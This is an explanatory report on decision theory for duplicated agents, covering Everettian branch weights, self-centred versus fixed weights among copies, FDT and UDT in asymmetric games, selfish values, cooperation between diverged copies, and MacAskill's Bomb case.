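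An earlier discussion, *Probability in the Everett World*, asks what in Everett's picture makes one caring measure better than another. It imagines a heretic who derives his weights from the wrong quantum state. Wallace answers that such an agent could value two acts differently even when they produced the same physical state, which violates state supervenience. This is a good objection to that heretic, but an agent could base her preferences on the correct state and still not care about successors in proportion to their weight.

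### What an agent may care about

Price bases both objections on the principle that decision theory places no constraint on what an agent cares about, except that it be real. In Everett's picture, the whole collection of branches is real, so an agent can have preferences about the collection itself. Maximising a weighted sum is one way to rank such collections. If she already ranks them another way, for example by how fairly they treat her successors, it would be irrational for her to follow the Born rule instead.

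Greaves anticipated this challenge. She compares an arbitrary ranking of collections of branches to an arbitrary ranking of lotteries in which only one result happens. Ordinary decision theory already rejects most such rankings of lotteries, even though someone could hold them without contradicting herself. Price replies that an ordinary lottery produces only one real result, so there is no collection of results to care about.

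At a conference in 2007, Greaves offered another reply. Problems of distributive justice involve different people, whereas all of an Everettian agent's successors are "me", so the agent can treat them as she would treat her own possible futures. Price thinks the only self who matters to a decision is the one making it. He imagines someone who wants a group of children to have as much total happiness as possible, and who learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He might now favour the child he expects to become, but rationality does not require him to.

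Greaves does not claim that the proof compels every rational agent. The earlier versions relied on Measurement Neutrality, the assumption that an agent is indifferent between two ways of measuring the same quantity if the payoffs are the same. Greaves accepts this assumption because the Born rule implies it, but she doubts that it can serve as a starting point. Different measuring devices can produce different patterns of branching, and an agent who cared about those patterns would have no reason to accept the assumption. She recommends treating the Born rule as nearly basic, partly because its rivals are so implausible. Wallace's 2009 version derives Measurement Neutrality from his other axioms, so the disagreement is now about branching indifference and state supervenience.

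*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) examines the concepts and axioms behind the proof and denies that it shows the Born rule to be rational for Everettian agents. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) argues that Deutsch's original derivation contains hidden assumptions. One is non-contextuality, the assumption that a result's probability does not depend on what else one measures at the same time. Wallace answers such worries by arguing that an agent who violated this condition would prefer an act to the same act under another description.

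Adlam and Barandes object more generally that no one can deduce a conclusion about probability from premises that don't involve probability. They also argue that any principle of rationality an Everettian adds will either conflict with the theory or lack justification. Greaves can avoid the first objection because she needs only a rule about how much to care about each branch, but she still needs a reason to say that rationality requires that rule. Price seems right that an agent can rank whole collections of branches by their fairness without contradicting herself. But Wallace's axioms give her a practical reason not to do so, because her successors may refuse to carry out her plans.

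### Copies without branch weights

In the lever case, A and B don't differ in anything like branch weight. If Everett is right, they wake up in the same branch, so its weight multiplies both payoffs. In a branch of weight 0.3, pulling contributes 0.3(6wA − 4wB), which is positive exactly when 6wA − 4wB is. The agent could use the Born rule to decide how much the whole outcome counts, but not how to weight A against B.

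If Wallace's argument were applied to ordinary copies, its symmetry step would compare a prize for A with the same prize for B, and then erase every record of which copy was which. An agent who cares about her original body will not be indifferent between the two outcomes, because for her the winner's identity is part of the reward. The step gives A and B equal weight only if she has no such preference.

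Even an agent who sees no important difference between her copies cannot accept all of Wallace's premises. Suppose she splits into A and B, and a prize for A alone is as good as the same prize for B alone. B then splits into two copies, who each have whatever B had. If splitting makes no difference in itself, a prize for A alone is as good as a prize for both of B's successors. But the three copies are otherwise alike, so by symmetry a prize for A alone is also as good as a prize for just one of B's successors. A prize for one of B's successors is therefore as good as a prize for both, although B would prefer both to have it.

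Everettian agents avoid this contradiction because the branches differ in weight. If A's branch has a weight of 1/2, B's successors have 1/4 each, and the symmetry step does not apply between them and A. An agent with ordinary copies has to give up one of the premises, and which one she gives up depends on what she cares about:

- If she adds her copies' payoffs, she rejects branching indifference, because another copy with a prize makes things better.
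- If she averages over all the copies, she rejects it too. When only A has the prize, B's split lowers the average from 1/2 to 1/3 of a prize.
- If she divides a copy's weight whenever that copy splits, she keeps branching indifference but gives A twice the weight of either of B's successors. She must then care about the order in which the copies were made, even when nothing else distinguishes them.

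Wallace's defence of branching indifference does not help the agent choose, because people could control an overnight duplication and count the copies. His defence of diachronic consistency is also weaker here. He writes that making a copy of oneself, sending it to do something dangerous and stopping it from shirking would be "arguably callous" but not irrational. He considers conflict between an agent and her successors irrational only when it is so widespread that she can no longer act.

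Wallace uses this point against David Albert's proposed counterexample, a rule under which an agent cares more about heavier successors. An Everettian who followed it would want her lucky successors to gain weight and her unlucky ones to lose it, and she might have to hire minders to make them do so. She would face such conflicts constantly, since she branches all the time. But in the coma example that Adlam adapted from Albert, the researchers fix each copy's mass before the agent wakes and bets, so copies who weight one another's welfare by mass have nothing to enforce, and Wallace's objection gives them no reason to abandon the rule.

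## What changes when a copy learns which one it is

In the lever case, A and B make the same choice because they reason alike and neither knows which copy she is. Suppose both have decided to pull, and just before they do, each finds a label on her wrist that reads "A" or "B". If both pull, A will still gain 6 and B will still lose 4. Should the label change either copy's mind?

### Fixed and self-centred weights

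Learning which copy she is should not change how a copy values pulling if the weights are fixed. If the agent went to sleep with a weight of 1 on A and v on B, both copies value pulling at 6 − 4v, whatever their labels say. B learns from her label that she is the one who will lose 4 units, but her calculation already included that loss.

A self-centred weight works differently. Let each copy give her own payoff a weight of 1 and the other copy's payoff a weight of w. Before she looks at the label, each copy thinks she is equally likely to be A or B, so she values pulling at

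½(6 − 4w) + ½(6w − 4) = 1 + w.

Once they have looked, A values pulling at 6 − 4w and B values it at 6w − 4.

| w | Either copy, before looking | A, after looking | B, after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 8 |

Both copies still want to pull only if w is between 2/3 and 1.5. Below 2/3, B cares too little about A's gain to accept her own loss. Above 1.5, A refuses because she minds B's loss more than she values her own gain, although B would accept the loss. When w is exactly 1, each copy weighs the two payoffs equally, so which copy she is no longer affects her ranking.

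LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if she would sometimes commit in advance to a different choice from the one she would make at the time. Its example is a person who values $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks equally, but would much rather have the $200 if both payments were a year later. A copy with a self-centred weight can change her mind in a similar way, but because she learns who she is rather than because time passes.

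### Being told "you are in Room 1"

Wei Dai put a problem like this to Armstrong in 2011, using the incubator. The incubator creates a copy in Room 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and another in Room 2 only if it lands tails. Someone tells a selfish copy that she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. How much should she pay for it?

Armstrong replied that she would give one answer beforehand and another when the time came. Before she knows her room, she can ask what she would want to do if she turned out to be in Room 1. If the coin fell heads, she would gain 1 − x, where x is the price of the ticket. If it fell tails, there is a 50% chance that she is in Room 2 and pays nothing, so she expects to lose x/2. The plan to buy is worth

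½(1 − x) − ½(x/2) = ½ − 3x/4,

and she should commit herself to any price below 67 cents. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she no longer cares about the copy in Room 2, and tails would cost her the whole of x. Buying is now worth

½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x,

so she will pay no more than 50 cents. Armstrong's explanation was that the news had changed her utility function as well as her information.

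He added that a copy who breaks her commitment might be open to exploitation. Suppose the ticket costs 60 cents. Before she knows her room, the plan to buy it is worth 5 cents to her, so she would pay 4 cents for a contract that obliges her to buy if she is in Room 1. When she learns she is in Room 1, the contract is worth −10 cents, and she would pay 9 cents to get out of it. She has then lost 13 cents and has no ticket, whichever way the coin landed. If she foresaw this, she could refuse the contract, but she would be giving up a plan she thinks is worth having.

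An agent with a fixed rule does not have this problem. If she adds the copies' payoffs, she will pay up to 50 cents both before and after the news. If she averages over all the copies who exist, she will pay up to 67 cents both times, because on tails she divides the loss between two copies. With the earlier coupon, the averaging agent paid less than the adding agent, but here only one copy can buy a ticket, whichever way the coin falls. Armstrong's selfish copy will pay up to 67 cents before the news, like the averaging agent, and up to 50 cents after it, like the adding agent.

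Armstrong's reply leaves the probability of heads at one half throughout. A selfish copy who revised her probabilities could avoid the conflict. If she is a halfer, she was certain to be in Room 1 on heads and had an even chance of being there on tails, so the news raises her credence in heads to

½ / (½ + ¼) = 2/3.

She then pays up to 67 cents, as she planned. A thirder would plan to pay up to 50 cents and would do so. Armstrong's copy departs from her plan because the news raises the weight she gives to the loss in Room 1 on tails from a half to 1, while the probability of tails stays the same. His later account of physical selfishness, in which a copy places no value on a heads world without her, also avoids this conflict, because she would pay up to 50 cents both times.

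### The guard and the inmate

Learning which copy she is can also break the link between a copy's choice and the other copy's. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a game in which someone duplicates a deterministic agent and randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each copy learns her role, and the two cannot communicate. In each pair of payoffs below, the inmate's comes first.

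| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard gets one unit more than the inmate would in the same position. Otherwise the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 4 if the other defects.

Exact twins in the symmetric game cooperate if they follow FDT. The guard and the inmate are also exact twins, yet both defect under the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT. In that formula, an agent imagines changing only her decision procedure's output for the observations she has actually made, not its outputs for all possible observations. The guard therefore considers what would happen if the procedure returned "cooperate" when given "I am the guard", and the inmate does the same for "I am the inmate".

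Once each copy knows whether she is the guard or the inmate, their shared decision procedure receives a different input from each. It could return "cooperate" for one and "defect" for the other without contradiction. The guard therefore treats the inmate's act as unaffected by her own, and defects to gain the extra 2 or 4 units. The inmate reasons the same way, and they end up with −1 and 0.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that changing one output would leave the other unchanged even if both had a common source, as one might expect when a single mind produces them. When an agent uses the formula to change an output, she cuts that output off from whatever produced it. So if the guard imagines herself cooperating, the common source and the inmate's act both stay the same.

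An EDT agent who learns her role still treats her choice as evidence about the other copy's choice. If she thinks the other copy will match her choice with probability q, as the guard she expects 4q − 4(1 − q) from cooperating and 6(1 − q) from defecting, so she cooperates when q is above 5/7. The inmate's threshold is the same. An EDT agent who is confident that copies in different roles will still choose alike can therefore cooperate where an agent using the FDT formula cannot.

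The formula does work in some other cases where an agent learns something before she acts. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay once in the city, so the driver does not believe their promises and leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so she usually gets the ride. Here the driver's decision depends on what the agent's procedure would output on the input "I have reached the city", which is the same input she has when she decides whether to pay. In the guard's case, the other player's decision depends on the output for a different input.

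Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, and they criticise EDT because its followers would sometimes give something up to remain ignorant. Agents who use the formula for FDT would do the same here. If nobody told the copies their roles, both would have the same input and would cooperate, for an expected payoff of 3.5 each. When they know their roles, they defect, and the expected payoff before the draw is −0.5 each. Each would therefore give up as much as 4 units to avoid finding out whether she is the guard.

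### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Before anyone assigns the roles, the agent can consider what she would like her copies to do in each role. She has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Inmate's payoff | Guard's payoff | Expected payoff before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as the inmate | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as the guard | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
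| Defect in both roles | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The best policy is to cooperate in both roles, so if both copies work out that policy and follow it, they cooperate even though they know their roles. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* concluded that an agent who expected to play this game would want to follow UDT instead of FDT. This result is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use.

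A commenter then pointed out a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT where agents choose among policies rather than single acts. According to the footnote, this matters in some problems with several agents, but not in any the paper discusses. The post's author accepted the correction and added it to the introduction. So the objection applies to the formula printed in the paper, but not necessarily to the preferred version. To model that version, one could add a single variable for the whole policy, let the agent change it, and make the guard's and inmate's outputs both depend on it.

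UDT went through the same revision. A LessWrong example illustrates this with a game in which an experimenter tosses a coin, shows an agent the result and lets her choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and gives her nothing if the two choices differ. Under the original theory, UDT 1.0, she works out the best choice for the result she has seen, so if she expects her simulated counterpart to choose $10, she chooses $10 too. Under UDT 1.1, she compares whole policies. Choosing $20 in both cases pays $20, choosing $10 in both cases pays $10, and any mixture pays nothing, so she always chooses $20.

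An agent who chooses single acts can reach the best result more easily in the coin game than in the guard's game. In the coin game, if she expects her counterpart to ask for $20, she will do the same and get the best result. But if the guard expects the inmate to cooperate and treats his act as independent of hers, she gains 2 by defecting.

A causal decision theorist will object that the best policy gives the guard no reason to cooperate once she knows her role, since defecting would earn her more whatever the inmate does. A defender of policy choice can reply that if this reasoning is sound for her, it is also sound for the inmate, and that an agent who expected her copies to reason this way would give something up to stop them. This reply explains why the agent would want to bind her copies beforehand, but it may not persuade someone who thinks it can be rational both to want to bind oneself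 and to defect if one is not bound. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some causal decision theorists accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time.

### Adding weights to the game

The original game has no weights. The calculation below, made for this report, introduces them to separate the effects of caring about the other copy from the effects of choosing a policy.

Suppose first that the players treat their choices as independent, and each gives the other's payoff a weight of w. If the guard cooperates, the inmate gets 3 + 4w from cooperating and 5 − 4w from defecting, so he should cooperate when w is above 1/4. If the guard defects, he gets −5 + 6w from cooperating and −1 from defecting, so he should cooperate when w is above 2/3. The guard's calculation has different numbers but leads to the same two thresholds:

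- below 1/4, each player should defect whatever the other does;
- between 1/4 and 2/3, each should cooperate if the other does and defect if the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable;
- above 2/3, each should cooperate whatever the other does.

In the middle range, two players who care about each other can still both defect. If w is 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 5 to the inmate and 5.5 to the guard, while mutual defection is worth −1 and −0.5. But a player who expects the other to defect would do worse by cooperating. More concern for each other removes this risk only when w exceeds 2/3.

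Now suppose the agent chooses a policy before the draw. If she gives copy A a weight of a and copy B a weight of b, each copy has an even chance of being the inmate or the guard. A policy that gives the inmate I and the guard G is therefore worth

a · ½(I + G) + b · ½(I + G) = ½(a + b)(I + G).

The weights multiply every policy's total by the same amount. As long as a + b is positive, the agent should choose mutual cooperation, which has the largest total, 7. She would choose it even if she cared a thousand times as much about A as about B. A self-centred weight cancels in the same way, because each copy thinks she is equally likely to have either role.

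Weights tied to the roles do not cancel. Let the inmate's weight be 1 and the guard's g. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 4g, and the policy in which only the inmate cooperates is worth −5 + 6g. When g is above 4, the second figure is larger, and the best policy is for the inmate to give up 8 units so that the guard can gain 2. If g is 5, for example, the two policies are worth 23 and 25. If g is below 1/4, the best policy is for only the guard to cooperate.

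An agent might have such weights if, for example, she expected the guard to live much longer and the inmate to forget everything that evening. Her copies could carry out the policy only if they knew their roles. The inmate would have no reason to abandon it, because with fixed weights he values the guard's gains as much as she does. If he had a self-centred weight of 0.5, cooperating with a guard who defects would be worth −5 + 3 = −2 to him and defecting would be worth −1 + 0 = −1, so he would abandon the policy.

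### Rewriting one's values before the split

A self-centred agent who can foresee these changes has a reason to prevent them. In the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a reader describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes the chooser will give the other copy the 2 units. She has an even chance of being either copy, so that choice is worth 1 unit to her, while the selfish choice is worth half a unit. But a copy who is still an egoist will take the 1 unit for herself. The original would therefore give up as much as half a unit to stop being an egoist before the split.

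What should she become? Suppose she has a credence of p in becoming A, and gives the other copy a weight of w. She then values any pair of payoffs, uA for A and uB for B, at

[p + (1 − p)w]uA + [(1 − p) + pw]uB.

Neither bracket contains the word "me", so she can give the brackets to both copies as fixed weights. If p is one half, the weights are equal, and she should want her copies to maximise the plain sum of their payoffs, even if she is entirely selfish. If she were selfish and thought it 90% likely that she would be A, she would give A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1.

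This argument for equal weights relies on self-interest rather than impartiality, and it works only while the agent is unsure which copy she will be. Once A has seen her label, p is 1 for her, and if she is selfish, the formula gives B no weight. The argument also assumes that the agent can sensibly have a credence about which copy she will become, so someone who thinks she will become both, or neither, cannot use it.

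The copied egoist illustrates Armstrong's point that selfishness is unstable. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study more generally when agents' properties "tile", meaning that the agents keep them over time. They sketch results for agents who maximise expected utility under several versions of UDT. An agent's self-centred weight is one property she would often choose not to pass on to her copies.

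### Where selfish values could come from

People seem to care more about themselves than about others, and they do not usually change their values to prevent this. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how to design an agent with such values and finds three possibilities.

One design makes the agent's utility depend on what it perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its future observations and rewards and tries to get as much reward as it can. Such an agent does not need an idea of who it is, because it only receives its own rewards. If someone copied it, each copy would care about its own rewards and not the other's.

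Another design gives the agent a fixed utility function about the world and a description of itself detailed enough to pick it out. Such an agent's selfishness is like devotion to a named person, and its values do not change as it learns more. Dai says human selfishness cannot begin this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain.

In the remaining design, the agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. A and B would care about each other until they read different labels. In terms of the earlier table, w would then fall from 1 to 0, and B would no longer want to pull the lever.

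According to Dai, only the agent with a fixed description of itself would be content to keep its values. The other two would have wanted to commit themselves to paying in a problem called counterfactual mugging, but they refuse when asked. In the usual version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth ½(10,000) − ½(100) = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent who cares only about what she can still perceive, or only about those who have also seen tails, gains nothing by paying.

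A commenter disputed the claim that a selfish agent needs a detailed description of itself, arguing that a brain can point to the person it belongs to, much as a number stored in a computer can refer to a place in that computer's own files. If the number is moved to another computer, it will refer to something else. This is a plausible account of how ordinary people can be selfish without knowing much about themselves. But duplication copies the pointer into a second brain, where it refers to a second person, so A and B again have self-centred weights. A description that lists only the agent's memories and character fits both copies equally well, so an agent who cares about whoever fits it will care about both. To favour A, the description would have to mention something that A and B do not share, such as the original body.

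Dai also asks what someone should do on discovering that observations have made her selfish. She could *freeze* her values, preventing any further change. An AI of the third design would do this, because it judges the change by the values it has now. A human might instead decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and *rewind* them to what they were before. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would not be selfish at all. A third option is to keep the inconsistent decision theory because she values having it. Dai does not decide among the three.

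If A and B freeze their values after reading their labels, each will always favour herself. If they rewind to the values they had before, they will weigh each other equally again and pull the lever. B can hardly justify rewinding by her current values, since she would lose 4 units. She would need a reason to think that her earlier values had more authority. It is also disputed whether UDT, which judges policies from an earlier point of view, can accommodate selfish values at all.

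### Bargaining between copies who have grown apart

So far, A and B have differed only in their payoffs and their labels. If they live apart for twenty years, they may also come to want different things and reason differently, and each may know too much about her own life to imagine that she could have been the other. They might still gain by cooperating, but they would have to agree on how much each of them counts. Armstrong leaves open this problem of how to divide the gains.

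In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld considers a similar problem for agents who live in distant parts of a very large universe and cannot communicate. They have different values but think alike about cooperation, so each can take her own willingness to help the others as evidence that they will help her. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that are impartial between them.

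Oesterheld argues against favouring oneself because it leaves some gains unclaimed. Suppose each of two agents can either keep 10 units or give the other 11. If each weights the other's utility at 0.8 of its own, the gift counts for only 8.8, so both keep their 10 units. If each uses a weight of 1, both give and both end up with 11. The smaller the gain from giving, the closer the weight must be to 1 for them to give. Oesterheld suspects that every biased compromise is worse for everyone than some other compromise, but he says he has no formal proof.

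Impartial weights need not be equal numbers, since each agent's utility function could have a different scale. One could rescale each function to run from 0 to 1, but this may heavily favour some agents. Oesterheld imagines one agent who cares mostly about a very rare outcome and another who divides all outcomes into good and bad. Usually the first has only a small fraction of a unit at stake, while the second may have a whole unit, so the compromise nearly always favours the second. A and B could compare their welfare directly on the morning they woke, but after twenty years they might no longer agree on how to do so.

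Oesterheld's preferred standard is that everyone should expect to gain the same amount from the compromise. He leaves several details open, including what each agent would have had without the compromise and whether someone who contributes more resources should gain more. Adjusting the weights alone may also not be enough to meet the standard. Suppose A and B have a second lever, which takes 1 unit from A and gives B 3, and let A's weight be 1 and B's be v. The original lever is worth pulling when v is below 1.5, and the new one when v is above 1/3.

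| B's weight | Levers pulled | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | original only | 6 | −4 |
| between 1/3 and 1.5 | both | 5 | −1 |
| above 1.5 | new only | −1 | 3 |

In every row, somebody would be better off with no agreement. At a weight of exactly 1.5, pulling the original lever doesn't change the weighted sum, so the copies could agree to pull the new lever and hold a lottery with a 40% chance of pulling the original one too. A would then expect 0.4 × 6 − 1 = 1.4 units, and B would expect 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4. They would have to bargain over the lottery as well as the weight, because every chance gives the same weighted sum.

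The result of a bargain also depends on what each side knows. In another of Oesterheld's cases, two agents will each control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. One agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the reverse is true of the other. Each can then send herself some cake or send the other agent 20% more. On the first day, neither knows which flavour the machines will make, and on the second day they learn that it is vanilla.

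If the two agents settled on equal weights on the first day, all the cake now goes to the one who prefers vanilla. If a portion is worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to an agent who doesn't, she gets 2.2 portions worth 4.4, and the other agent gets nothing. The other agent would like to change the weights. Doubling her own weight would make each agent send cake to the other, which would be worth 1.2 to her and 2.4 to the vanilla lover. But if each flavour was equally likely, equal weights had an expected value of 2.2 for each agent on the first day, compared with 1.8 for weights they would later revise and 1.5 for no cooperation. Both should therefore have wanted to fix the weights before they learned the flavour. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to the original weights, even though one of them will probably regret it.

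The agent can choose weights for both copies before she splits into A and B, an opportunity that strangers lack. She may not foresee how their lives will diverge, but that ignorance makes her choice impartial. If she says nothing, A and B could still try to work out what she would have chosen.

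## Whether the decision theory or the utility function settles the rule

On one view, an agent who sets the weights for A and B before she splits cannot get them from her decision theory. The theory determines only how she should act on her utility function, which must already contain the combination rule. If so, two FDT agents could weigh A and B differently, and an FDT agent and a CDT agent could weigh them the same way. Some writers think, however, that an agent who follows FDT or UDT is already committed to caring about her copies.

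### What goes into the formulas

The formal definitions support the view that the rule is an input. In Yudkowsky and Soares's expected-utility formula, U can be any function that assigns a number to each outcome, as long as the numbers are bounded so that the sum stays finite. They set no condition on how U treats copies. They also rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise expected utility. The theorem does not specify how the agent should work out what would happen if she acted, and EDT, CDT and FDT differ on this. Joyce wrote that decision theories "should not be seen as offering competing theories of value".

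An EDT agent needs a set of probabilities and a record of her observations. A CDT agent also needs a causal graph, and an FDT agent needs a graph that includes logical dependence. All three theories represent value in the same way, with a variable V for the utility of the outcome that occurs.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with three agents in Newcomb's problem: Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT, and Fiona follows FDT. All three have the same V, the money they take home, but they don't all make the same choice. Eve and Fiona each expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so they take only one. Carl reasons that the second box adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains, so he takes both.

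In the lever case, one can keep the decision theory the same and change V instead. Suppose V is 6 − 4v when both copies pull, where v is B's weight. Fiona then pulls when v is 1 and doesn't when v is 2, though the rest of her calculation is the same.

UDT keeps the two parts separate as well. McAllister lists what a designer must specify for a UDT agent. The list includes the inputs it might receive, the outputs it might produce, the programs that make up the world, and the histories that might result from running them. The designer must also supply a utility function U over those histories and a "mathematical intuition" M, which estimates how likely each history would be if the agent produced a given output. On receiving input X, the agent picks the output Y that has the largest value of

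EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where E is a full set of histories, one for each program, and the sum runs over all such sets. In the lever case, M connects the output "pull" with the history in which both copies pull, and U says what that history is worth. When Dai revised UDT so that agents choose whole policies, M had to change, because it now estimates the effects of a policy. U stayed the same.

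In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, UDT leaves the designer to decide how much each possible world counts, as well as how much each copy in it counts. Dai supposes that the agent comes with a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over their combined execution histories. If the agent's preferences about each program are independent of the others, one can write them as a probability for each program and a utility for each history. Dai models counterfactual mugging, the problem in which a predictor asks for $100 after a coin toss, as a program with one run for each side of the coin. The agent's stated goal weights each run by one half. A designer who cared about only one side of the coin could replace these weights with 1 and 0.

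### Does FDT value every copy equally?

In 2023, the online writers omnizoid and Heighn debated whether FDT is a theory of rational choice. According to omnizoid, FDT describes a good kind of agent to be but gives bad advice to someone who already exists, because she has no reason to accept a loss for the sake of other agents who reason as she does. A commenter replied that such a person could not credibly accept a gamble that pays $20 on heads and costs $1 on tails, since she would refuse to pay on tails.

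Another commenter suggested that the two sides really disagreed about values. On this view, "FDT" values all its copies equally in cases like these, while "CDT" cares only about the copy it finds itself to be, so the argument about which is more rational is mostly about words. Heighn answered that FDT does not value anything until someone gives it a utility function. A selfish FDT agent cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma without caring about her twin.

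The commenter agreed that the difference in values was separate from the difference between the theories, and had used quotation marks for that reason. They were suggesting only that the difference in values reproduces how people usually expect FDT and CDT agents to behave when one copy makes itself worse off to help others. Both twins gain from cooperating in the twin game, so it is not such a case.

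Wei Dai thought the commenter had identified one reason many people find UDT counterintuitive, but denied that the dispute was mainly verbal. He also corrected the commenter, saying that a UDT agent's utility function may give her copies different weights, as long as those weights stay fixed whatever she observes.

Heighn is right about the formulas, and the twin game shows that FDT does not require concern for one's copies. It is harder to tell whether a difference in values could explain the disagreement in cases where somebody gets hurt.

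### Burning to save a hundred dollars

The best-known case of this kind is Bomb, from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and she must pay $100 to take it. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it predicted she would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

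CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, while an FDT agent takes Left and burns. MacAskill objects that the FDT agent's choice violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each act would lead to should choose the act with the highest utility.

The FDT agent has ordinary values, and her utility function ranks losing $100 far above burning. She takes Left because she reasons that if her procedure returned "Left" when shown a bomb, the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty.

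Heighn defends this choice, valuing the agent's life at $1,000,000. Before anyone has seen the boxes, a policy of taking Left even if it contains a bomb has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000, or $10⁻¹⁸. A policy of paying whenever there is a bomb costs almost exactly $100, because an agent with that policy will nearly always find one.

Could unequal weights make paying the better policy? Let the agent's losses have a weight of 1 if the predictor judges her correctly and W if the predictor misjudges her. The policy of taking Left costs her something only when the predictor is wrong, and the policy of paying costs her something only when the predictor is right. Paying is therefore better when

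10⁻²⁴ × 1,000,000 × W > 100,

so W must be greater than about 10²⁰, or a hundred billion billion. MacAskill does not discuss weights, but this figure follows from his case and Heighn's price for a life. With a less reliable predictor, the necessary weight is much smaller.

| The predictor is wrong once in | Weight at which the policies are equally good |
|---|---|
| 10,000 cases | 1 |
| 1 million cases | 100 |
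| 1 trillion cases | 100 million |
| 1 trillion trillion cases | 10²⁰ |

An FDT agent with equal weights would therefore pay if the predictor made a mistake more than once in 10,000 cases.

It also matters who receives the extra weight. If it goes to whoever sees a bomb, which may seem a natural way to favour the person in danger, taking Left remains the better policy however large W is. An agent whose policy is to pay nearly always sees a bomb, so W multiplies the $100 she pays as well as the loss of a life under the other policy, and it cancels out when the two policies are compared.

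### Copies who exist and copies who might have

One could describe the FDT agent as burning to death so that other versions of her can keep their $100. Whether those versions exist depends on how the predictor works.

MacAskill's predictor uses a simulation, but Dai noticed that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty box on the left, she takes it because it is free. The real agent can then find a bomb there only if the predictor made a mistake. What she does on seeing a bomb does not affect the prediction, so a UDT agent pays the $100, as other agents do.

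If the simulated agent sees a bomb, anyone who sees one must wonder whether she is the simulation. Dai describes how a selfish person might reason. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she should pay.

Now suppose she gives the real person's payoff a weight of w if she is the simulation, and her own payoff a weight of 1 if she is real. Even a CDT agent may now have a reason to take Left, because the simulation's choice causes the prediction. Let p be her credence that she is the simulation. Taking Left saves the real person $100 if she is the simulation, and costs her $999,900 more than paying if she is real. She should take Left when

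100pw > 999,900(1 − p).

If w is 0, she pays as long as there is any chance that she is real. If w is 1, she takes Left when p is above 0.9999. But if she divides her credence equally among the people she expects to see a bomb, p depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to pay, the real person will almost certainly see a bomb too, so p is about one half and she pays, as she expected. If she expects to take Left, a real person will see a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases. She is then almost certain to be the simulation, so she takes Left, again as she expected.

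The commenter's suggestion works fairly well here. A CDT agent can behave like an FDT agent if she cares about the real person as much as herself, but not if she cares only about herself. The suggestion works less well if the predictor relied on notes about the agent's character instead of a simulation. Then the case involves only one person, and the woman who would have found an empty box is that same person in a history that did not happen. A CDT agent who cared equally about every copy of herself in the universe would still pay, because her death would not help any of them. An FDT agent would still take Left, provided the notes captured her decision procedure accurately enough.

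So equal concern for copies cannot be the whole difference between the two agents. Without a simulation, W applies to the same woman in two possible histories, not to one copy relative to another, and has the same effect on her choice as making the predictor's mistake more probable. Another commenter suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. If so, no predictor could be this reliable without creating a copy, but the suggestion is a large claim about consciousness to rest a decision theory on.

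The combination rule matters more if all the cases are real. Imagine 10²⁴ copies of the agent, each with her own pair of boxes, and a predictor who misjudges exactly one of them. If their policy is to take Left, one copy dies and the others lose nothing. If their policy is to pay $100 each, they lose about $10²⁶ in total. An FDT agent who adds up the losses takes Left. One who considers only the worst-off copy pays, because losing $100 is better than burning to death. Both agents follow FDT and agree about what would happen under each policy.

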